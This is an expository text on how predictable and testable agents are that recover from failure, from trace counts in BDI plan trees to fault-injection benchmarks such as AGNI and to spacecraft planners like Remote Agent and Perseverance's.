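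Suppose an agent's goal is to settle an invoice. One plan is to read the invoice, verify the account, match the invoice to an order, get approval and pay. Verification and approval are subgoals, each with two one-action plans. The agent can verify the account by using the supplier register or telephoning the supplier, and it can get approval from a manager or a deputy. A second plan for settling the invoice uses the supplier's payment portal and has the same structure but different actions. In this tree, j = k = d = 2.

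Let S be the number of successful traces that a goal or plan can produce, and F the number of failed ones. A bottom plan has S = F = 1, because its only action either works or fails. For a plan with k subgoals g,

S(plan) = S(g)^k

F(plan) = 1 + [F(g) + S(g)] · [1 + S(g) + … + S(g)^(k−1)].

The formula for F adds up the places where the plan can break. For a goal with j plans p, the count depends on whether the agent can recover. Without recovery, it picks one plan and the goal succeeds or fails with it:

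S(goal) = j·S(p) and F(goal) = j·F(p).

With recovery, the goal fails only if all j plans fail, which can happen in j! orders. It succeeds if some number i of plans fail before one works:

F(goal) = j!·F(p)^j

S(goal) = Σ j!/(j−i−1)! · F(p)^i · S(p), summed over i = 0 to j−1.

For the invoice tree, working from the bottom up, these give:

| Part of the tree | No recovery: successful, failed | With recovery: successful, failed |
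|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan (one action) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Subgoal | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Upper plan | 4, 13 | 16, 31 |
| Top goal | 8, 26 | 1,024, 1,922 |

With recovery, an upper plan can fail in 31 ways: at its opening action (1 way), at its first subgoal (2), at the middle action after any of the 4 ways of achieving that subgoal (4), at the second subgoal (4 × 2 = 8) or at the closing action (4 × 4 = 16). The top goal succeeds if the chosen upper plan works (2 × 16 = 32 ways) or if that plan fails and the other works (2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways).

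An agent with 14 actions in its library, which uses 5 of them in a run without failures, has 2,946 possible traces, including 8 in which nothing fails. Without recovery, it would have 34 traces in total. Winikoff and Cranefield tested the underlying model on JACK, an industrial BDI platform, by forcing every choice and every action failure in two small trees. JACK produced exactly the traces they had predicted, 6 for one tree and 162 for the other.

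### Recovery makes the outcome easier to predict and the route harder

The number of possible traces soon becomes too large to mean much. With three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers of goals, the library has 363 actions, and a run without failures uses 25 of them. There are 1,594,323 successful traces without recovery and about 10^107 with it. Recovery also raises the number of failed traces, to about 2.6 × 10^107.

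Yet the agent fails far less often, because each of those failed traces needs many separate things to go wrong. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the chance that the agent misses its top goal if every action fails 5 percent of the time:

| Layers of goals | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.86% |

The three-layer agent would score 0.19 without recovery and 0.97 with it on the outcome score that Rabanser and colleagues use. Recovery therefore helps someone who only needs to know whether the invoice gets paid, but it makes the task harder for someone who has to say beforehand which steps the agent will take.

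The low failure rates assume that each action fails independently of the others, but unexpected events often cause several actions to fail together. If all three plans for a goal use the supplier register, an outage breaks all three at once, and three plans are no better than one. Winikoff and Cranefield also dropped the assumption that the agent always has a usable plan left. With a 5 percent chance at each attempt that no plan applies, the three-layer agent misses its goal 12.8 percent of the time.

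A raw count also overstates how hard the route is to predict, because it gives a trace that requires six failures the same weight as one that requires none. At a 5 percent failure rate, the 8 traces with no failure account for 77 percent of the small invoice agent's runs. The 80 traces with at most one failure account for 96 percent, and the 426 with at most two account for 99.6 percent.

This doesn't work for the larger tree. Only 28 percent of its runs would avoid a failure, and a single failure allows about 1.7 trillion traces. Even when at most a tenth of the actions in any trace fail, Winikoff and Cranefield count nearly 10^48 traces.

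### An industrial agent and ordinary programs

Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the traces of a business-process agent at the carmaker Daimler, because real plan libraries are not regular trees. The agent's published diagram shows 57 goals, with alternative plans only at the lowest level. The agent has 294,912 successful traces if nothing fails, and between about 10^12 and 3 × 10^20 with recovery, depending on whether each lowest-level plan contains one action or four. The developers had specified ten test scenarios, and reported that testing effort grew noticeably with the size of the model and that it was hard to define conditions that gave the right behaviour in every scenario. This is only one system, chosen because few companies publish enough detail to analyse, but it suggests that the large numbers are not just due to the use of regular trees.

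An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops can have at most about 7 billion paths, while a BDI agent with 62 actions (j = k = 2, d = 3) has about 2.5 × 10^13 traces. The gap is usually larger, because few programs come near the maximum. Programs of seven statements, for example, have at most 12 paths and 4.4 on average.

### Testing every branch instead of every path

These counts matter for testing only if a tester needs to cover every path, and software testers seldom try to. A more common minimum is branch coverage, in which every choice in the program goes each way in at least one test. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) calculates that the agent with 62 actions needs 141 tests for this, which a team could write, and the agent with 363 actions needs 6,391. Switching recovery off hardly reduces these numbers, because recovery multiplies the combinations of choices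 but adds few new ones.

By this measure, BDI agents are also closer to ordinary programs. If about 1 percent of a program's statements handle errors, as studies of real code suggest, a 62-statement program needs up to 122 tests. At three of the four sizes Winikoff compared, the agent needed more tests than the program. At the fourth, the agent needed 1,585 tests and the program up to 6,940.

Branch coverage can miss failures that depend on what happened earlier in the run, however. Take again the agent that pays and then records the payment, and whose second method is to pay and use a backup ledger. It has seven possible traces, and four tests are enough to cover every branch:

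| First payment | Record | Second payment | Backup record | Supplier paid | Among the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | | | once | yes |
| fails | | works | works | once | yes |
| fails | | works | fails | once | yes |
| works | fails | fails | | once | yes |
| fails | | fails | | never | no |
| works | fails | works | works | twice | no |
| works | fails | works | fails | twice | no |

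Across the four tests, each action succeeds at least once and fails at least once, but none of the tests pays the supplier twice. Winikoff and Cranefield defend path coverage because a plan may behave differently after a failed plan has already changed the world. A sensible compromise is to cover every branch, then add the combinations in which an action that can't be undone comes before a recovery. In this example, that means adding the last two rows.

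### What a limit on recovery buys

If there are too many traces to test, a developer can try to reduce them. Two of the remedies that Winikoff and Cranefield consider are to keep the tree shallow and sparse and to switch recovery off. They point out that both sacrifice the flexibility that makes BDI agents attractive. But a developer can also limit recovery without removing it. Applied to the small invoice agent, the same recurrences give the following figures, again with a 5 percent failure rate:

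| Limit | Possible traces | Chance of missing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,946 | 2.2% |
| Stop at the third failed action | 1,138 | 2.3% |
| Stop at the second failed action | 302 | 4.4% |
| Stop at the first failed action | 34 | 22.6% |
| Try alternatives in a fixed order | 144 | 2.2% |
| Fixed order, and stop at the second failed action | 27 | 4.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from being able to recover once. A second recovery helps a little, and any further ones hardly matter. More actions can fail in a longer task, so the cap on recoveries would have to be higher to give the same benefit.

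A cap on recoveries ends traces early but doesn't remove them. The agent that stops at its second failure has 80 traces in which it settles the invoice and 222 in which it stops partway, perhaps leaving an approved payment unsent. A tester therefore needs to examine the states in which a capped agent can stop, and the developer has to decide who takes over from there.

Fixing the order of alternatives reduces the number of traces by about 95 percent without making failure more likely, because the agent still tries every plan before it gives up. When nothing fails, there is only one trace, as in a fixed pipeline without branches. But the best alternative may depend on the situation. For example, phoning the supplier is a poor first choice at midnight, and a rule that depends on the time of day brings some of the traces back.

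Each extra plan also increases the number of possible traces. Giving the invoice agent a third way to settle an invoice, with the same shape as the other two, would lower the chance of missing the goal from 2.2 to 0.3 percent, but it would multiply the number of traces by 93, to 274,026. That may be worthwhile if the plans fail for unrelated reasons. If they all depend on the register, the third plan adds just as many traces but little reliability.

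### Agents that forget what they have tried

All these counts assume that the agent remembers which plans have failed. Winikoff and Cranefield note that if the agent instead starts on the goal again after each failure, it can choose the same failing plan repeatedly, and the set of traces becomes infinite.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem in language-model agents. They took 300 partly finished runs of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest completed tool call. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was present and in 48.8 percent when it was missing. Agents often lose such records during long tasks, because the surrounding program summarises the history to fit the model's context window.

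Keeping the record did not eliminate repeated calls over a whole task. The model made at least one repeated call that returned nothing new in 29.0 percent of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3 percent when it had summaries. Summaries that listed the actions already tried barely helped. Chen and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, but the model still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3 percent of tasks. Such a blocker still limits the agent's effects on the outside world, since a repeated payment request would never reach the bank. Training the model to prefer its own later, non-repeating actions worked better, cutting the share of tasks with repeats from 57.3 to 6.1 percent.

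A developer can't simply forbid repetition, because retrying is sometimes correct. An agent that calls the register every ten minutes during an outage repeats the same call and gets the same error, which Chen and colleagues would count as a loop. Developers usually allow repetition up to a cap, and most agent frameworks provide one, such as a maximum number of turns or a recursion limit.

A cap works only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public code repositories and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as each response included a web search request, and added the search results to the next prompt. The code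 had an exit command, but it ended only an inner loop, so only the model's output could stop the outer one.

Fewer than 1 percent of the repositories had a confirmed problem. That figure is a minimum, because the tool looks only for loops that are visible in the code. Hou and colleagues found that 92 percent of its alarms were correct, but they did not measure how many loops it missed. Nested caps can also allow more attempts than a developer expects. If a tool makes up to three attempts per call, and the workflow step that uses it can run three times, the agent can make nine attempts.

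### Restricting actions and proving invariants

Another way to bound an agent is to limit which actions it has. Removing a tool rules out everything that depends on it. An invoice agent that can't edit supplier records will never change an account number there, whatever it does after a surprise. But limiting the tools doesn't much help predict the order in which the agent will use the remaining ones. An agent with six tools and a limit of ten steps can produce more than 72 million sequences of tool names, and cutting it to four tools still leaves about 1.4 million.

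A tool with a very wide range of uses, such as a command line, weakens this guarantee because it can do the work of the tools a developer removed. The guarantee is also weaker because a tool's effect depends on the arguments the agent supplies. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks and compared every pair of runs. The order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the similarity of arguments was only 0.69. Most of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as changes in the wording of a search. But the account number in a payment is also an argument, and a list of permitted tools doesn't restrict which account the agent pays.

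An invariant, a statement that holds in every trace, can limit the behaviours that recovery makes possible. The preconditions of the six-step invoice plan imply one, that verification comes before the first payment. Only three of the 720 ways to order the six steps satisfy the preconditions, and all three put verification before payment. The invariant also holds in longer runs, however often the agent replans, because only verification supplies the fact that payment needs. This proof doesn't require counting traces, so it holds even when there are infinitely many.

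Trying to prove an invariant can also reveal a gap in the action descriptions. The table of preconditions lets the agent verify one account and pay another, so the fact recording the verification needs to name the account, and the payment has to go to that account. The table also lacks the "not yet paid" precondition that would rule out a second payment. With a language-model agent, these invariants hold only if a program blocks actions whose preconditions are false.

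For larger systems, Winikoff and Cranefield suggest model checking, in which a program searches all the states an agent can reach and can check large groups of them at once. In 2014, such programs could handle only small agent systems. Winikoff and Cranefield also advise treating an agent like a pilot or a surgeon, whom no exam can test in every situation, and building safeguards around it, such as a second check.

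### Agents without a plan library

The recurrences themselves do not apply to language-model agents, because such an agent has no fixed number of plans per goal and so there is no value of j to put into the formulas. The agent can think of a plan that nobody listed, try a failed plan again in different words, or treat an error as a success. A developer can still count the branches of a workflow that surrounds the model, but needs a different kind of evidence about what the model does inside each step.

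Repeated runs provide some counts of the tool sequences agents actually use. Yagubyan found averages of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required several searches, and found 2.3 to 4.2. These numbers are very small compared with the millions of possible sequences. But neither study made any tool fail, so the figures correspond to the invoice agent's 8 failure-free traces, not to its 2,946. To measure how many sequences recovery adds, a tester has to cause failures.

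In Mehta's study, models answered 82 to 87 percent of questions correctly when their ten runs followed at most two different sequences, and 41 to 65 percent when they followed four or more. Part of the gap arose because harder questions produce more variety and more errors. For the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, no link remained after Mehta controlled for difficulty. A BDI agent takes extra routes when something breaks and it switches to a working alternative. Nothing broke in Mehta's runs, so the extra routes more likely came from a model that was unsure what to do. Variety in runs without failures is therefore poor evidence that an agent will recover well.

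There is better evidence that recovery keeps outcomes stable. When Rabanser and colleagues injected tool and login faults with 20 percent probability, most models stayed close to their normal success rates. This result fits the BDI calculation, although the faults were simple.

When analysing an agent's possible routes, it can help to count states and choices instead of whole sequences of actions. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges equivalent states from several runs of a task into one graph. In one household task, ten successful runs contained 60 actions, which reduced to 11 states and 14 different transitions. Half the runs began by looking around and half went straight to a particular countertop, but all ten later reached the same state and took identical actions from there. An observer could have confidently predicted the actions after that shared state, but could hardly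 have predicted how a run would begin.

The result depends on which states count as equivalent. Ma and colleagues include relevant information from the agent's history in each state, because the agent can face the same surroundings in two runs but have different information. If the invoice agent's states left out whether it had already paid, the graph would merge a run about to pay for the first time with one about to pay again. If they recorded the whole history, almost no states would match and the graph would be as large as the list of traces. For a payment agent, a reasonable state would include the facts in its preconditions and a record of every action it can't undo.

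## Testing recovery by making the plan's assumptions false

A tester who waits for surprises to happen on their own will see few of them, and the results can look more reassuring than they should. Suppose an invoice agent completes n independent test runs without paying an unverified account. If it makes such payments at a rate of p per run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1 percent.

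That bound applies to an average run, and most runs contain no surprise. If 5 percent of runs contain one, the 3,000 runs include about 150 surprises, and the bound on misconduct under surprise is 3/150, or 2 percent. An agent that pays an unverified account in one of every 100 outages would still complete 150 outages without a violation 22 percent of the time. The surprises will also differ. If they fall evenly into five kinds, the tester has 30 runs of each kind and a bound of about 10 percent for each.

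To lower the bound for runs with a surprise to 0.1 percent, the tester could do 60,000 ordinary runs, or 3,000 runs with a surprise caused in each. Causing surprises deliberately helps even more when a particular surprise is rare. For example, the agent that pays a supplier twice does so if the ledger goes offline after the payment but before the agent records it. If such an outage happens once in 1,000 runs, a test of 500 ordinary runs has a 61 percent chance of missing it. A tester who switches the ledger off at that moment needs only one run to find the fault, provided the agent always responds the same way.

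Testers have to choose which surprises to inject, and a clean result covers only those kinds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat error injection as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers stress a system so that rare failures appear sooner. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. "No unverified payments in 3,000 runs" leaves out the conditions. "No unverified payments in 300 runs with the register down for ten minutes" is a narrower claim, but a reader can tell what it covers. Injected runs also can't show how often the register goes down in practice, so that figure has to come from the logs of real operation.

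### Two spacecraft that replan

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe. One component made plans, another carried them out and a third diagnosed faults. The developers had tested the program by varying expected scenarios, which exposed 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run it about 3,000 times on Earth. Less than 24 hours into the flight experiment, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine.

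The cause was a deadlock between two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains that each thread was waiting for an event that only the other could supply, so neither could continue. The deadlock needed very unlikely timing, and it had not occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean runs put its chance below 0.1 percent per run, but only for runs like those on the ground. Havelund and colleagues note that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in flight. The deadlock also has more chances to occur during a long flight than during a short test.

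The team also injected four faults during the flight: a camera stuck on, an electronics unit that stopped working, a faulty sensor and a thruster stuck off. Remote Agent recovered from all four. The only fault that stopped it was one in its own code, which the team had not planned.

In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had already found an error of the same form in another part of the program, using a different method, model checking. A process could check for new events, see none and go to sleep, missing an event that arrived between the check and the sleep. A model checker tries every order in which the threads can take their steps, so it finds errors even when they depend on unlikely timing. Writing a simplified model of the code took about 12 person-weeks, and each check then typically took 20 seconds or less. With a language-model agent, this method could cover the surrounding program, such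 as its retry and approval logic, but not the language model's choices.

The Perseverance rover on Mars has used an onboard planner since October 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, and that the planner had been used for more than 400 plans by December 2025. Revisions start when, for example, an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 55 scheduling cycles per Martian day and notes that each revision is a branch point. Earlier spacecraft planners were tested mainly on whole scenarios. That was not enough for Perseverance, so the engineers focused on testing single capabilities, such as heating or the dependencies between activities.

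The rover's engineers often had to provoke the behaviour they wanted to check. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how they injected temperature readings and changed parameters. Their 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements. The team dropped a plan for formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have varied the conditions at random. By then the rover had spent about 500 Martian days working from fixed sequences, so the engineers had real plans and data to replay, which few developers of a new agent have.

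Operators also use simulation to predict what the rover will do with a given plan. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator, built from the rover's own flight software, that makes a schedule, simulates its execution and reschedules when something changes. Its forecasts can be wrong because activities on Mars take longer or shorter than simulated, which changes when the rover reschedules, and because temperature and battery charge are themselves predictions. Connell and colleagues warn that the schedule on the rover can differ greatly from the one made on the ground. For the first months of use, the ground tools automatically added constraints that fixed the order of activities and limited how far each could move in the schedule, which gave operators limits they could rely on even if a forecast was wrong.

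A single simulated day shows only one possible course of events. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes prototypes of a Monte Carlo method, which simulates many executions of a plan, and of a display that shows the range of outcomes. In *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, a search based on such simulations set the priorities of activities better than a fixed assignment did. The rover's scheduler places activities in priority order and never revises earlier placements, so most of the uncertainty lies in its inputs. A language-model agent can respond differently to identical inputs, so a tester has to run even the same surprise more than once.

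### Finding an assumption and breaking it

The rover's engineers knew what their planner assumed because they had designed it. A language-model agent that works through a command line can solve a task in many ways and rarely states what it is relying on. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, developed a procedure called AGNI that finds such assumptions and makes them false:

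1. A strong model, the solver, attempts a task several times. AGNI drops the task unless at least one attempt succeeds.
2. An analyser model reads the attempts and lists what they take for granted about the environment, such as that a certain directory is writable.
3. A model proposes changes to the environment, each of which makes one assumption false. The instructions and the success test stay the same.
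4. The model builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the adapted solution works and the original one fails.
5. The solver attempts the changed task. AGNI keeps it only if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt shows adaptation and no attempt cheats the success test.

A change can affect what the agent observes, which actions it has, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds. In the invoice example, a tester might learn from successful runs that the agent assumes the register returns account numbers in one format. The tester would change the format, then confirm that the agent still has a way to verify the account. Both halves of step 4 matter because a success would not show that the agent can adapt if the original solution still worked, and a failure would not show that it can't if no solution worked.

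Singh and colleagues used AGNI to obtain pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections of command-line tasks: 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. They ran each of seven models five times on each task. The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals: original, changed | TB-Lite: original, changed | Terminal-Bench 2: original, changed |
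|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0%, 74.5% | 93.2%, 71.7% | 88.8%, 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5%, 61.9% | 65.0%, 39.5% | 75.9%, 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7%, 74.7% | 83.6%, 58.3% | 73.8%, 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4%, 74.2% | 70.2%, 49.3% | 66.0%, 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6%, 29.4% | 52.7%, 17.6% | 28.0%, 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9%, 35.5% | 48.3%, 16.6% | 40.0%, 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5%, 23.6% | 32.4%, 10.3% | 21.1%, 6.9% |
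| Average gap | 30.7 points | 26.0 points | 16.5 points |

Newer models have since appeared, so the table is better evidence of the pattern than of what the best agents can do now. Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. Success on the original tasks also did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones. The order of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed. Singh and colleagues found that the reversals persisted when they expressed each model's loss as a share of its original success rate.

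Expressing losses as shares of the original successes also makes gaps easier to compare, because a model that rarely succeeds can lose only a few points. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 had similar gaps of about 14 and 12 points, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi-2.6 only a sixth. The average gap on that collection, 16.5 points, also understates the loss, because the average success rate was only 56.2 percent before anything changed.

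The gaps don't predict how much an agent's success rate will fall in use, because AGNI keeps only changes that break a working solution. The forecast also needs the share s of real runs that contain such a change:

expected success = original rate − s × adaptation gap.

With the Endless Terminals figures, if 5 percent of runs contained a surprise (s = 5 percent), GPT-5.4-mini would succeed in 92.9 percent of runs and Kimi-2.6 in 91.8 percent. Kimi-2.6 would succeed more often only if more than about 12 percent of runs contained a surprise. An organisation that mainly wants invoices paid could therefore reasonably choose GPT-5.4-mini, even though it recovers less well, while one worried about what happens during outages might not.

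GPT-5.5 filled every role in AGNI, so the changes were based on a single model's behavior. Other models might have worked in ways that the changes didn't affect. Singh and colleagues checked this and found that between 90.7 and 99.0 percent of runs on the changed tasks interacted with the changed component, and at most 2.7 percent succeeded by avoiding it. The tests leave out tasks that become impossible, changes that GPT-5.5 could never overcome, and runs in which several things change.

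### From recognising a change to revising the plan

An agent can fail a changed task because it doesn't know what changed, or because it knows but can't adapt. To distinguish these causes, Singh and colleagues told the agent in its instructions exactly what had changed, without advising it how to respond. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7 percent of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. An operator who knows that the register will be down on Tuesday may therefore prevent many of the failures by saying so in the prompt.

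It would be natural to conclude that the agents hadn't noticed the change, but their traces show otherwise. Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5 judge mark how far each run got, from encountering the change to recognising that something was wrong, diagnosing the cause and revising the strategy:

| Stage reached on changed Endless Terminals tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
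| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change equally often. In the runs where they recognised it, GPT-5.5 nearly always revised its strategy, while Grok-4.20 did so about 59 percent of the time. The weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. The judge is a version of one of the tested models and could favour that model, but the automatic tests of task completion show an even larger difference.

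Disclosure probably helps so much because the agent learns which assumption is false, and learns it before building a strategy on that assumption. A monitor that only signals that something has gone wrong may therefore help much less.

Whether a model gets through these stages also depends on its settings. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5 to 61.9 percent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four points lower at high effort. A recovery test at one setting is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will recover at another.

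Training can improve an agent and still widen the gap between its success on original and changed tasks. Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary command-line tasks. Its success on the original Endless Terminals tasks rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent, but on the changed ones only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent. They then trained the model again from the start, replacing half of the tasks with changed ones. Success on changed tasks unseen in training rose to 27.6 percent, with hardly any loss on the originals. In a similar experiment, success on changed tasks rose from 29.5 to 37.9 percent when the model labelled each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying and the training used these labels too. The labels could also help an observer follow a recovery, if they match what the agent does.

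### What other recovery benchmarks change and score

Several other benchmarks from 2026 test agents under changing or hidden conditions, and their scores are very different from AGNI's. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4 percent of tasks. In *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.8 percent. Much of the difference may come from what each benchmark changes and how it scores the result.

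| | AGNI | STT-Arena | AdaPlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One assumption is false from the start | The state or the tools change during the run | Nothing; hidden constraints come to light |
| How the agent learns of it | By running into it | By observing tool results or asking a simulated user | Feedback names each constraint that its plan violates |
| What the agent produces | Actions | Actions | A written plan, which nobody carries out |
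| What counts as success | The original task's automatic tests pass | Checks on the final state pass | Model judges find no violation and rate the plan highly |
| Impossible tasks | None | Yes, judged by a model | None intended |

STT-Arena contains 227 tasks, each with a trigger that pairs a condition with an effect on the world. For example, the price of a flight may change while the agent is booking the cheapest one. Like AGNI, STT-Arena confirms that the trigger breaks a plan that would otherwise work. It also compares four models on versions of the tasks with and without triggers. All four did worse with the triggers, and their ranking changed substantially. Allowing eight attempts per task instead of one helped, but the best model still solved fewer than half of the tasks.

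In some of the tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent passes if it recognises this and tells the simulated user. An agent that called every task impossible would get full marks on these tasks and fail all the others, so the scores on the possible and impossible tasks are informative only when read together.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three common errors, all of which an invoice agent could make. The agent may act on an outdated state, for example by repeatedly calling the register's old address. It may misread the cause, for example by treating a legal block on a supplier as a typing mistake in the account number. It may also revise its plan sensibly but never check the result, for example by moving a payment to next week's run and reporting success although that run excludes the supplier. AGNI's stages end with the revision, but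 its completion rates suggest the same weakness. Grok-4.20 revised its strategy in 47.1 percent of runs and completed the task in 35.5 percent, so about a quarter of its revisions did not lead to success.

AdaPlanBench is a narrower test, made up of 307 household tasks with hidden constraints on what is available and what the user wants. An agent asked how to get the wrinkles out of a suit might propose ironing it and learn that there is no iron. If its next plan uses another source of high heat, it may learn that the user is worried about heat. The exchange ends when a plan violates no constraints, when the turns run out, or when two plans in a row violate only constraints the agent already knows about.

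AdaPlanBench resembles the disclosed version of AGNI's tasks because the agent learns from the feedback what the problem is. It therefore tests whether an agent can revise a plan and remember what it has learned, but not whether it can detect or diagnose a surprise. On average, the ten models repeated a violation of a known user constraint about once in every two tasks, and of a known household constraint about once in every three or four. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it proposed a second unregistered account after the approver had rejected the first.

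A plan can also satisfy every constraint and still be bad. A check for violations alone would have passed Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan in 91.2 percent of tasks, but only 34.5 percent of all its final plans also met the judges' standard for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Since nobody carries out the plans, the scores can't show what an agent would do after an action had changed the world.

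*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful results for newer models. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent has to work out a hidden rule that determines the best action in each case, and the rule changes without notice during the run. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. Scores were 6.2 points higher on average when the rule stayed the same, but GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, which suggests that its main difficulty was learning the initial rule rather than adapting to the new one.

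How much an agent investigated was a poor predictor of how well it adapted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the most queries, an average of 113 per episode, but came third. The four best models ranked in the same order on overall score and on how accurately they identified what had changed. This agrees with the AGNI traces, in which success depended more on diagnosing the change than on noticing it. But Wang and colleagues used an artificial task, so their scores can't be used to update AGNI's table.

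In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) also changed how well the agent's own actions worked, for instance by making its moves less reliable partway through a game. They report that the ranking of five models depended on board size. Each model played only 50 games per size, so a typical success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and chance may explain some of the reversals. The evidence for ranking reversals in AGNI is stronger, with 700 runs per model on the original Endless Terminals tasks and another 700 on the changed ones.

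All of these scores measure only the result, so an agent that pays an invoice first and verifies it afterwards would still pass. Checking whether the agent broke a rule along the way requires a separate test.

### Repeating the same surprise

A success rate over many tasks also hides whether the agent responds to one surprise in the same way each time. The consistency measures of Rabanser and colleagues can help here, although they designed them for repeated runs under unchanged conditions. Besides the outcome score, (2p − 1)² for a share p of successful runs, they calculate an order score from every pair of runs of a task:

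order score = 1 − average of (edits needed to turn one run into the other ÷ length of the longer run).

Their score for types of action is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical.

Suppose the invoice agent performs the same six steps in five ordinary runs and pays the supplier every time. Both the outcome and order scores are 1. The tester then repeats the task five times with the register down. In three runs, the agent waits, tries again and pays, which takes eight actions. In the other two, the lookup fails and the agent passes the invoice to a clerk, which takes four actions. Turning one kind of run into the other takes five edits. Six of the ten pairs mix the two kinds, so the order score falls to 0.63. The outcome score, which counts only payment as success, falls to 0.04, and neither drop could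 have been predicted from the perfect scores in the ordinary runs.

The two responses may still follow a predictable rule. If the outages varied in length, an agent that always waits up to an hour before calling a clerk would produce this mixture. The tester should therefore keep outage length fixed within each set of runs and vary it between sets.

Five runs is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should have an outcome score of 0, but a score computed from five runs averages 0.2 because the share of successes varies by chance. For the same reason, small differences between low scores mean little.

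Most models kept close to their normal success rates when Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, which seems to conflict with AGNI's large gaps. The likely explanation is that retrying can overcome the injected faults but not AGNI's changes, which persist and are included only if they make the original solution fail. If each call fails independently at Rabanser and colleagues' fault rate of 20 percent, three attempts in a row all fail less than 1 percent of the time, so a good score for fault handling may show only that the agent retries.

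In the same study, many models were more sensitive to a reworded request than to a technical fault. A recovery test that always uses the same instructions can miss this, so some of the repeated runs should state the task in different words.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, not how well anyone can foresee its actions. They ask the agent for its confidence after it has finished. An invoice agent that reports 80 percent confidence on each of 100 invoices and pays 80 of them correctly is perfectly calibrated, even if it takes different steps every time. But its confidence scores don't show which 20 went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately as discrimination, which is whether successes get higher confidence than failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has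 not on one of their two benchmarks.

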